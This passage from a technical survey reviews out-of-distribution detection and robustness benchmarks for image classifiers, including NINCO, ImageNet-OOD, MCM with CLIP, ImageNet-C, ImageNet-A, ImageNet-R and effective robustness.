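The contrast with CIFAR fits the idea that broad pretraining matters, since the pretraining data here were much narrower and came from the benchmark itself. But the task also differs in many other ways. For example, a DNA fragment of 250 letters may not contain enough information to identify a new kind of bacterium.

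### Were the outliers still unknown?

The Vision Transformer had very probably learned to recognize trucks, dogs and ships before it was tested on them. Hendrycks and colleagues identified 153 classes, mostly dog breeds, in the smaller 1,000-class ImageNet that are related to those of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-21k has about 20 times as many classes. CIFAR-10 pictures were outliers only relative to the fine-tuning data. Fort and colleagues come close to saying this when they compare the broad familiarity a network gains from pretraining with the everyday knowledge of the person who took their test.

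This changes what the result means, but the result is still useful. Many of the irrelevant inputs a deployed classifier receives will be ordinary things its pretraining covered, and the classifier still has to distinguish them from its own classes. But the cleaning robot in the 2016 example had never encountered a pet, and a high score on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of how well a classifier will detect inputs that are missing from both its training and pretraining data.

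One could test the effect of the overlap by pretraining a network without the classes related to CIFAR-10 and measuring how well it detects CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained such networks in 2019, but to study other kinds of robustness. Leaving out the 153 related classes lowered accuracy on adversarial images by only about one point, so this benefit of pretraining hardly depended on the overlap. Detection may depend on it more, because the network has to tell CIFAR-10's trucks from CIFAR-100's pickup trucks.

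In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) deliberately chose familiar outliers, from classes that the networks had seen in pretraining. They froze networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-100. The outliers were ImageNet test and validation pictures, excluding classes that overlapped with the normal data. Some of the networks had learned from labels, while others were self-supervised, meaning that they had learned from pictures alone, for instance by giving similar embeddings to altered copies of one picture.

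The table shows AUROC with MSP as the score. The two ImageNet columns are for separate sets of familiar outliers, with 30 and 20 classes.

| Network and pretraining | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 30 classes | ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, labels | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| ResNet, BYOL | 76.5% | 72.9% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| ResNet, SwAV | 76.3% | 73.3% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
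| ResNet, MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 69.2% | 49.2% | 53.9% |
| Transformer, labels | 75.7% | 75.7% | 89.5% | 90.8% |
| Transformer, iBOT | 78.5% | 74.4% | 55.5% | 62.4% |
| Transformer, DINO | 76.5% | 73.3% | 56.6% | 64.0% |

Familiarity with the outliers helped the networks that had learned from labels and mostly hurt the others. The transformer trained with labels detected familiar outliers far better than it detected CIFAR-10 pictures. The two self-supervised transformers were more accurate on CIFAR-100, but they detected some of the familiar outliers only slightly better than chance.

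Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the embeddings cluster. Training with labels pulls all pictures of a class together, so a familiar outlier class forms a tight group that tends to lie outside the regions of the new classes. Self-supervised training doesn't do this, so the pictures of a class spread out and some fall inside those regions. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since their diagram of the decision boundaries is an illustration and not a measurement.

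Other scores that rely on the new last layer didn't reliably solve the problem. For the MoCo v2 network, the energy score did worse than MSP, with an AUROC of 34.9% on the outliers from 30 ImageNet classes. CLIP had a similar weakness when Miyai and colleagues trained a last layer on its embeddings. It scored 68.0% on these outliers, compared with 93.4% for a transformer trained on labels.

The method that worked ignored the classifier and measured the distance from an input's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour among the normal training pictures. This score raised the MoCo v2 network's result from 49.2% to 100%. Such a perfect result is suspicious, because the distance may have reflected differences in sharpness as well as content. CIFAR pictures are tiny and become blurred when enlarged to the size these networks expect, while the ImageNet pictures are sharp. When the normal data were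 the sharper photographs of Caltech-101, a collection of about 100 kinds of object, the nearest-neighbour score still beat MSP for most networks but reached only 96% to 99%.

These experiments can't settle how much the overlap helped the Vision Transformer in 2021. Miyai and colleagues count CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar because its pictures are small, even though ImageNet contains the same kinds of object. Their results and DINO's weaker score in the earlier comparison fit the idea that labelled pretraining on similar classes helped. Their results also show that a pretrained transformer is not enough by itself. On CIFAR-10 pictures, their frozen transformer, pretrained with labels, scored 75.7%, no better than older networks trained from scratch. Fort and colleagues got 91.9% with the same scoring method, but they used a larger transformer and a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned the whole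 network.

### Where the scores stand

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) still gave about 96% as the best result on this test without outlier examples. It called the most popular OOD benchmarks saturated and set out to generate harder ones. Newer pretrained networks may well have passed 96% since then, but a higher score would be hard to interpret, because part of the gain would come from rejecting mislabelled pictures and vans that look like buses. With 100 labelled examples per outlier class, a detector had already reached 99.67% in 2021.

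Near-OOD inputs were still hard to detect for networks trained from scratch in the 2023 OpenOOD comparison, where MSP and the energy score stayed near 80% for CIFAR-100. To interpret a score on this test, a reader therefore needs to know what data the network was pretrained on, which often matters more than the detection method.

Mukhoti and colleagues also object that "near" and "far" have no definition that doesn't depend on the model. Results from 2021 support this objection. The Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 was worse at detecting photographs of scenes such as streets and rooms, at about 94%, than at detecting the CIFAR-10 images that had been the hard test.

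## Rebuilt image tests and the claim that detectors answer the wrong question

Overlap between normal classes and outliers, as with CIFAR's trucks and pickup trucks, was a much bigger problem in tests built around ImageNet-1K. Its 1,000 classes cover so many everyday things that it is hard to find photographs without any of them. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random pictures from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K objects, ignoring unclear cases.

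| OOD test set | Share of pictures with an ImageNet-1K object |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (living things) | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy / hard | 53.4% / 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is obvious from the class names. Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet-1K has one for hay. The largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly coincides with ImageNet's "mushroom" class. Other overlap is only visible in the pictures. Photographs of table knives often include a plate, and the "striped" pictures in Textures often show zebras. Plates and zebras are both ImageNet-1K classes.

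These mistakes penalize good classifiers. One supposed outlier shows a pole beside an empty desert road. A Vision Transformer confidently recognized the pole, an ImageNet-1K class, and the test counted this as a missed outlier. A weaker ResNet-50 didn't recognize anything confidently, and the test counted that as a success. The mistakes also limit the best possible score. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID pictures would accept about 57% of Places (0.95 × 59.5%), and the test would count all of those as errors.

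When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated pictures, FPR95 fell by more than half in some cases. It also fell further for the Mahalanobis distance than for MSP, so the contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

### NINCO

Their replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from Species, and the others include dishes, scenes and nursing-home objects. The three researchers checked every picture themselves and dropped any that showed even part of an ImageNet-1K object. They interpreted the class names broadly. ImageNet's orangutan class gives the scientific name of only the Bornean species, but it also lists the word "orangutan", so they did not count a Sumatran orangutan as an outlier.

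They then tested eleven detection methods on a wide range of networks. The best combination was the Mahalanobis distance with a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but this distance often did worse with other networks. In the OpenOOD comparison of the same year, the Mahalanobis distance had been close to chance on near-OOD images. The relative Mahalanobis distance was the best or nearly the best method for most networks, and one of the few that improved on MSP fairly consistently.

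Pretraining mattered here too, but only some kinds helped. With the best score for each network, those trained only on ImageNet-1K all performed roughly equally, and most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21k did clearly better. Several networks pretrained in other ways, including with CLIP's captions, were among the most accurate classifiers but surprisingly poor detectors.

Even the best combination accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions. It also accepted 84% of donuts, which networks confuse with bagels, and 69% of plates of spaghetti bolognese, which they confuse with carbonara. But a Vision Transformer trained to name the ImageNet-21k classes, which include fur seals, labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly. A network can therefore distinguish fur seals from sea lions in a picture if it is trained to.

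Bitterwolf and colleagues also collected 17 kinds of artificial picture that any detector should reject, such as plain black or white ones. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the pictures. The Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and ViM (a score that combines the embedding with the logits) each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one network trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey picture, while MSP rejected them all. A broken camera or a covered lens can produce pictures like these, so developers should test for them separately, even when a detector does well on photographs.

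### New classes without a new style

NINCO's pictures come from several sources, so a detector might respond to a difference in style rather than to the new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove that possibility in *ImageNet-OOD* by taking their outliers from ImageNet-21k, whose pictures were collected in the same way as those of ImageNet-1K.

First they removed the ImageNet-1K classes, all broader categories that contain them and all narrower ones within them. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream. They also removed every kind of organism, because ImageNet's hierarchy is unreliable for living things and doesn't list cattle under "herbivore". They spent 20 hours picking classes that people can tell apart from the normal ones, which excluded pairs like viola and violin, and another six hours checking the pictures. The final dataset has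 31,807 pictures in 637 classes. It contains no fur seals or spiders, so it leaves out some of the cases that detectors found hardest in NINCO.

The table shows average AUROC for 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. In the last column, a detector has to reject both pictures from new classes and normal pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | All errors, ImageNet-OOD |
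|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 65.9% |

ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from a different source. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH does slightly worse than MSP, and none of the nine methods in the full comparison beats MSP by even one point. MSP is also the best at catching errors.

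Yang and colleagues explained why the largest logit does slightly better than MSP on new classes. The two scores rank pictures of new classes almost identically, but the largest logit gives higher ranks to normal pictures that the classifier has mislabelled. The standard test rewards this, as Jaeger and colleagues had complained.

The researchers also found that newer scores are highly sensitive to style. MSP, energy and ViM all rated a photograph of an ostrich as more normal than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. When the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, but MSP rated it as more normal than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD, energy 83.7% and ViM only 61.6%. The same tendency appeared beyond this single photograph. When the researchers compared new classes with unusual renderings of familiar classes at similar distances from the training data, energy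 and ViM were better at detecting the renderings.

Another check applied the detectors to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about what is normal. A detector should score about 50% with such networks, and the detectors did on ImageNet-OOD. But they rated blurred pictures as unusual and noisy ones as normal, so some of their response to image quality does not come from training.

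These results are less discouraging for pretrained networks, because Yang and colleagues didn't test any. They are compatible with the NINCO results, where pretraining on ImageNet-21k produced the largest gains. The newer scores seem to add little to an ordinary image classifier and much more to some pretrained ones.

### A perfect OOD detector

Farquhar and Gal (2022) had already questioned the goal itself in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticizing the usual definition of OOD data as any data from a different distribution. They proposed four narrower types, called transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and warned that people might mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

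Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued, much as Jaeger and colleagues did, that a safety monitor should catch errors. They defined a model's scope as

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one. A monitor should reject everything outside this set. The definition depends on the model, as it should, and it avoids having to decide where the training distribution ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 pictures in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. There is no obvious step at which the pictures become OOD.

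They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which dataset each picture came from, to see how much it would help. In the tests with new classes, its median recall of the classifier's errors was below 93%, because it accepted every normal picture that the classifier had mislabelled. It did worse on altered pictures and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

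Even these figures overstate how useful the detector is, because the test sets contain so many outliers. Suppose a classifier with 94% accuracy receives 10,000 normal pictures and 10,000 pictures of new classes. It makes 600 errors on the normal pictures and 10,000 on the others, and a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of these 10,600 errors. If only 100 pictures show new classes, the classifier makes 700 errors and the same detector catches 14% of them.

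Guérin and colleagues also suggest a small improvement that takes almost no extra work. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training data, including examples that the classifier gets wrong. When the researchers left those examples out, the average share of errors caught by one type of monitor rose from 75% to 77%, and precision hardly changed.

### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues went further in a 2025 ICML position paper, *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*. They argued that better scores and cleaner test sets can't repair these methods, because the scores measure something other than whether an input came from a different distribution. They later extended the argument to other kinds of model.

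Li and colleagues say that scores based on the logits, such as MSP and energy, answer the question "Is the model uncertain about which ID label to assign?" A classifier can be uncertain about a normal picture, for example when it shows objects from several classes, as many ImageNet photographs do. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the normal data, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD dropped to around 60%. A classifier can also be confident about a picture of a new class if the picture has the features that separate the known classes. In one of their examples, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

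Across 14 networks and three sets of outliers, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the other logit scores were also above 60%. But one of the sets was Textures, and Bitterwolf and colleagues had found ImageNet-1K objects in a quarter of its pictures. Li and colleagues single out its "striped" class, on which every logit score was close to chance. If they used the original pictures, some of those "outliers" were zebras that the classifier was right to accept. Contamination can't account for all of the high average, though, because FPR95 was also high on ImageNet-OOD.

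Their example from language has a similar problem. Their model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they tested it on SNLI, a dataset whose sentences come from image captions, every logit score classified at least 95% of the pairs as normal. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, and a confident answer may be quite reasonable.

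Scores like the Mahalanobis distance measure how far an input's embedding is from those of the training data. To show how this can fail, Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7% when dogs were the outliers. Training didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the embeddings of dogs lay almost entirely among those of cats.

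### The oracle test

Three classes are an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also measured how much information the embeddings of large networks contain for telling ID from OOD pictures. For each network and set of outliers, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of ID and OOD pictures and tested it on other pictures from the same two sources. They call this classifier an oracle because it is trained on outliers, which a real detector would not have in advance. They treat the oracle's 1 − AUROC as error that no score computed from those embeddings can remove.

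With ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, this error was still over 5% for the largest version of DINOv2, a Vision Transformer pretrained on a very large set of unlabeled images. The error fell very slowly as networks grew.

Calling the oracle's error "irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary. If normal inputs lie between −1 and 1 on a line, and outliers lie equally often below −2 and above 2, a linear classifier does no better than chance, while distance from zero separates the two groups perfectly. The estimate may not be far off for embeddings, since they have hundreds of dimensions or more and linear classifiers usually do well there. An oracle error of 5% also means an AUROC of about 95%, far above what the usual scores achieve on ImageNet-OOD.

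The gap between the oracle and those scores is probably the more serious finding. Li and colleagues recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD embeddings, and kept whichever number of directions worked best. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average across four networks, and closed nearly all the gap for the Vision Transformers among them. So the embeddings often contain the information a detector needs, mixed with a lot of irrelevant variation.

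Which directions are useful depends on the outliers. The 32 directions that helped one Vision Transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist. A developer who doesn't know what outliers to expect therefore can't choose the directions in advance. The relative Mahalanobis distance is designed to discount irrelevant directions using only normal data, but it improved the Vision Transformers' detection of ImageNet-OOD little or not at all.

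Li and colleagues make a different argument against ensembles and Bayesian methods, which measure how much the plausible versions of a model disagree. They argue that with unlimited normal data, only one version would remain plausible and the disagreement would vanish, although outliers would still exist. In their experiment, detection got worse as the training data grew, but they varied only the last, linear layer of a network. Whole networks can agree on all normal data and still disagree elsewhere, so the argument applies less clearly to deep ensembles.

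### How far the argument reaches

The argument is strongest for new classes. A classifier's training doesn't require it to represent what makes an unknown class different, and the fur seals in NINCO show the consequence in a strong pretrained network. The argument is weaker when a monitor is meant to catch likely mistakes. A photograph of a cluttered desk is a normal input, but a classifier that must choose one label for it may well choose the wrong one. Uncertainty among the known labels is then close to what the monitor should measure, which fits MSP's good results at catching errors.

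Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally helps. They compared 54 networks and found that more accurate classifiers were usually better at detecting ImageNet-OOD with MSP. AUROC was much higher for the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but the pictures in ImageNet-OOD come from that same collection. Bitterwolf and colleagues had tested whether pretraining on ImageNet-21k especially helps with the NINCO classes that overlap with it, and found no substantial difference. Only one NINCO class takes its pictures from ImageNet-21k, so the higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD may come more from pretraining on the same pictures than from pretraining on the same kinds of object.

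It is also unclear what a method that answers the right question would look like. Li and colleagues call for methods that are at least designed to estimate the probability that an input is OOD, but don't offer one. Any such estimate requires an assumption about what outliers look like, as the likelihood ratio does.

What counts as OOD also depends on which differences matter to the user, and the data alone can't determine that. Li and colleagues imagine normal data with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a typical dog breed is 100 times rarer than a typical cat breed, so a model of breeds would rate dogs as much more unusual than cats. That difference is irrelevant to someone who wants to find animals other than dogs and cats.

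### Classes defined by text

Users of models such as CLIP name the classes that matter to them in text, and in research with CLIP, an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of those classes. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that the traditional definition no longer works, because CLIP's pretraining covers so much that a user's outliers have no particular relation to the limits of its training data.

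A standard method is Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which Ming, Cai and colleagues introduced in 2022. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP turns the picture and each text into embeddings, and s_k is the cosine similarity between the picture and the text for class k. The score is

MCM(x) = max_k exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

and a low value means an unusual picture. This is MSP with a temperature, using similarities to texts as the logits. The old formula has therefore carried over almost unchanged, and it needs no training pictures.

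MCM also keeps a weakness of softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores, so a picture that matches every text badly can score as high as one that matches its class well. On NINCO, MCM and another method that used CLIP without further training could not compete with ordinary ImageNet classifiers, although both CLIP methods did well on the artificial pictures.

The change in the task matters more than the formula, because whether an image is OOD now depends on the list of text labels. If a veterinary practice sets up a filter with labels for cats and dogs, a photograph of a rabbit is OOD. Once someone adds "a photo of a rabbit", the same photograph is normal, even though the network hasn't changed. CLIP could probably have named the rabbit before the label was added, so success at this task, as with the CIFAR-10 results, is little evidence of how a model will handle something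 unfamiliar to it.

The new task has also changed which problems researchers study and how they test detectors. Miyai and colleagues counted papers that used models such as CLIP and appeared at leading venues up to June 2024. They found 13 on OOD detection, six on finding physical defects and similar anomalies, and none on open-set recognition, which they think has merged with OOD detection. Work on recognizing a single normal class had nearly stopped, partly because CLIP had already reached about 99% on the common tests. Researchers now often make the tests harder by splitting ImageNet's classes into known and unknown, and they usually give the detector few or no normal pictures.

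### Where people still want image detectors

Factory inspection may be the clearest case. Whether a scratched part is unusual hardly depends on what a large model has learned about the world, and normal parts vary little. Miyai and colleagues describe industrial inspection as a very active area. Its two standard test sets, MVTec-AD and VisA, contain images of industrial products.

Miyai and colleagues say that a driving system should alert the driver and hand over control when it encounters an unfamiliar scene. Guérin and colleagues mention self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones, and some of these researchers had separately evaluated monitors for emergency drone landings. A black frame from a failed camera is a simple fault to catch in such systems, but the tests with artificial pictures show that developers can't assume a good detector will catch it.

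In medicine, the right response to an unfamiliar image depends on how it differs from the training images. A skin photograph with a ruler in it may differ from all of them, but the ruler does not change the diagnosis. Li and colleagues think many users would prefer a model that copes with images from another hospital to one that only flags them. A scan of the wrong body part is different, because no diagnosis the model can give would be right.

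All of this is evidence of demand for detectors, but much weaker evidence that they are used. Guérin and colleagues tested their monitors on CIFAR pictures and house numbers, and NINCO and ImageNet-OOD used existing photographs. None of these studies reports how a detector performed in a car or a hospital, how many alarms it raised there, or how people responded.

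## ImageNet-C and its successors, and where their authors went

The 2016 agenda included building models that stay accurate when their inputs change and models that detect the change. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test of how accurate ImageNet classifiers remain under such changes.

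### Fifteen ways to damage a picture

Hendrycks and Dietterich took ImageNet's validation pictures and damaged them with 15 algorithms, which they grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Each algorithm has five levels of severity, so every picture exists in 75 damaged versions. Most of the effects imitate problems that real cameras have. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost forms on a cold lens. The fog algorithm draws a new cloud for each picture. The damage can range from negligible at the lowest severity to nearly hiding the object at the highest.

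They discouraged training on the 15 corruptions. Earlier experiments had found that a network fine-tuned on one type of blur performs poorly on others, so a network trained on all 15 corruptions could score well and still fail on a sixteenth. They supplied four extra corruptions, including spatters of rain or mud, for developers who needed something to tune on. The test measures average accuracy on corruptions that don't depend on the classifier, whereas adversarial images test the worst case.

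Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided by the errors of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E^AlexNet_{s,c}

E_{s,c} is the share of pictures the model labels wrongly under corruption c at severity s, and the sums run over the five severities. Suppose a model's errors in fog are 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55%, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The sums are 175 and 350, so the model's corruption error for fog is 175/350, or 50%. The average corruption error over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet's is 100% by definition.

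A model can make half as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted pictures simply because it classifies clean pictures better. To allow for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's error on clean pictures before dividing. If the model in the example gets 5% of clean pictures wrong and AlexNet 40%, its relative corruption error is (175 − 25) / (350 − 200) = 100%. Fog raises both networks' error rates by 30 points on average, so the model's whole advantage in fog is the one it already had on clean pictures.

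They found roughly that in real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, the clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative mCE rose from 100% to 105%. They concluded that accuracy gains explained most of the improvement and that robustness itself had barely changed.

A companion set, ImageNet-P, tests whether a model's predictions stay stable across sequences of more than 30 frames, in which a picture changes very slightly from one frame to the next. When the picture gradually changed in size, a ResNet-18 changed its prediction between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time.

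### What lowered the error

The same paper tried several remedies on or against ResNet-50.

| Network | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-50, contrast evened out in every picture | 23.6% | 74.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% |
| Multigrid, which works at several scales at once | 24.6% | 73.3% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% |
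| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% |

DenseNet-121 is slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but handles corrupted ones better, so clean accuracy doesn't fully determine robustness to corruption. The larger version of each architecture did much better on corrupted images than the smaller one. ResNeXt-101 had a relative mean corruption error (relative mCE) of 80%, so its accuracy fell less than AlexNet's when images were corrupted.

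Training on altered pictures worked too. One method repaints the training pictures in the styles of artworks, so that texture becomes a poor guide to the label and the network relies more on shape. It brought ResNet-50's mCE down to 69.3%. A later method, AugMix, blends several randomly altered copies of a picture. DeepAugment sends each picture through an image-to-image network with deliberately scrambled weights and trains on the distorted result. By 2020, a ResNet-50 trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment did better on ImageNet-C than a network pretrained on about 1,000 times as much labelled data.

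At that point the special training methods looked like the way forward. New test sets complicated this almost at once.

### ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-R

Software generates the damage in ImageNet-C, but Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected unedited photographs that networks get wrong. To build ImageNet-A, they downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran them through two ResNet-50s. They removed a picture if either network labelled any of ten crops correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear and picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, this process reduced 81,413 downloads to 8,925, then 1,452, and finally 80. The complete set has 7,500 pictures, and the researchers estimate that people label about 90% of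 them correctly.

ImageNet-A excludes easy images to isolate classifiers' remaining weaknesses. Classifiers associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They labelled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame.

A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A, but a low score was almost guaranteed because the set was built from pictures that other ResNet-50s had misclassified. It is more informative that quite different networks also failed. A small vision transformer scored 19.0% and a larger one 28.2%, while ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on typical pictures of the same classes. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on four fifths of ImageNet-A didn't improve its score on the remaining fifth, so the pictures do not share one simple pattern that a network could learn.

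ImageNet-O applies the same selection to OOD detection. Its 2,000 pictures come from ImageNet-22K classes outside ImageNet-1K, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class. One example is a *T. rex*, which is not an ImageNet-1K class, although triceratops is. Like the later ImageNet-OOD, the set is meant to change the class but not the style. Using MSP, ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and ResNet-152 scored 18.0% on a precision-based measure where chance is 16.7%. The set has aged less well than ImageNet-A, partly because a fifth of its pictures turned out to contain an ImageNet-1K object and because, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned, it becomes trivial for a network trained on ImageNet-22K.

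In an appendix to the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also explain that they left Outlier Exposure out of their tests because its creators, Hendrycks among them, had been unable to make it work on ImageNet-1K at the usual image size. This makes Wang and colleagues' disappointing results on large datasets in 2024 less surprising.

ImageNet-R tests whether classifiers still recognize objects when the style of the image changes. ImageNet's makers had asked for photographs only, so for *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, origami and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 correctly labelled 92% of ordinary pictures of these classes but only 36% of the renditions.

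The methods that helped on ImageNet-C had very different effects on the new datasets. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with one change at a time.

| Change to ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 36.1% |
| Training against adversarial attacks | 1.7% | 31.4% |
| Training on stylized pictures | 2.3% | 41.5% |
| Training with AugMix | 3.8% | 41.1% |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.1% | 41.3% |
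| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 11.4% | 37.2% |

A larger network does better on both drawings and hard photographs. Stylized training helps only with the drawings, whose textures are unusual, and pretraining helps only with the photographs. On ImageNet-R, combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave the best result for a ResNet-50, 46.8% accuracy.

A ResNeXt-101 pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures scored 75.8% on ImageNet-R, compared with 42.5% without that pretraining. But people post drawings and toys on Instagram, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they can't determine whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for that network. The same uncertainty applies to the CIFAR-10 detection results with pretrained transformers.

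### Does robustness just follow accuracy?

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, thought that the field was giving robustness methods credit for ordinary accuracy. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. For the 78 models with no special robustness training, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. (ImageNetV2 is a second test set that other researchers built by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Every model does worse on it.)

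They defined effective robustness as whatever a model achieves beyond this trend:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the shifted-test accuracy the trend predicts. If standard models that score 76% on ImageNet score 64% on the shifted test, a model that scores 76% on ImageNet and 70% on the shifted test has an effective robustness of 6 points. A model that scores 80% and 70% has less, because the trend predicts more than 64% for it.

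Judged this way, most robustness methods gave no benefit on unedited photographs. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, and even these exceeded the trend by only one or two points. More data did not always help, and one network trained on 300 million pictures fell slightly below the line. Taori and colleagues also found that success on artificial corruptions at best weakly predicted success on natural shifts, which cast doubt on the value of ImageNet-C.

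Effective robustness can be misleading on its own. In a test on consecutive video frames, networks trained against adversarial attacks exceeded the trend by 6.7 points on average, but they were 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than the same networks without that training. They lost so much accuracy on easy frames that the drop from easy to hard frames looked small. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask for a gain in accuracy under shift.

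ImageNet-R was partly an answer to this paper. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on renditions by 10.7 points, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same classes stayed almost unchanged (92.1% before and 92.0% after). The trend doesn't account for that gain, and the shift is real because people made the renditions for their own purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and every method that improved accuracy on ImageNet-C's artificial blur and other corruptions also improved it on these photographs.

 

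The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because whether a method helps depends on the kind of shift. DeepAugment and similar methods mostly disturb texture and fine detail, so they help when those change. They did little for a change of country in Hendrycks and colleagues' own storefront test. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shop fronts from Google Street View mislabelled 27% of new ones, 28% of those photographed two years earlier and 57% of those in France. No training method the team tried brought the French figure below 55%, and they concluded that no method helped on every kind of shift.

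### CLIP in 2021

In January 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that CLIP narrowed the robustness gap, the difference between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted data, by up to 75% compared with a standard ResNet-101. The two models had the same accuracy on ImageNet, although CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures.

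| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

Because the two models are equally accurate on ImageNet, the old trend would predict equal scores in every row. Some of the gaps may overstate CLIP's advantage, though. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that ResNets misclassified, which puts a ResNet at a disadvantage there. CLIP learned from pictures and captions across the internet, which must include many drawings and toys. ImageNetV2 has neither problem, and the gap there is 5.8 points, still several times what Taori and colleagues had found for other models trained on more data.

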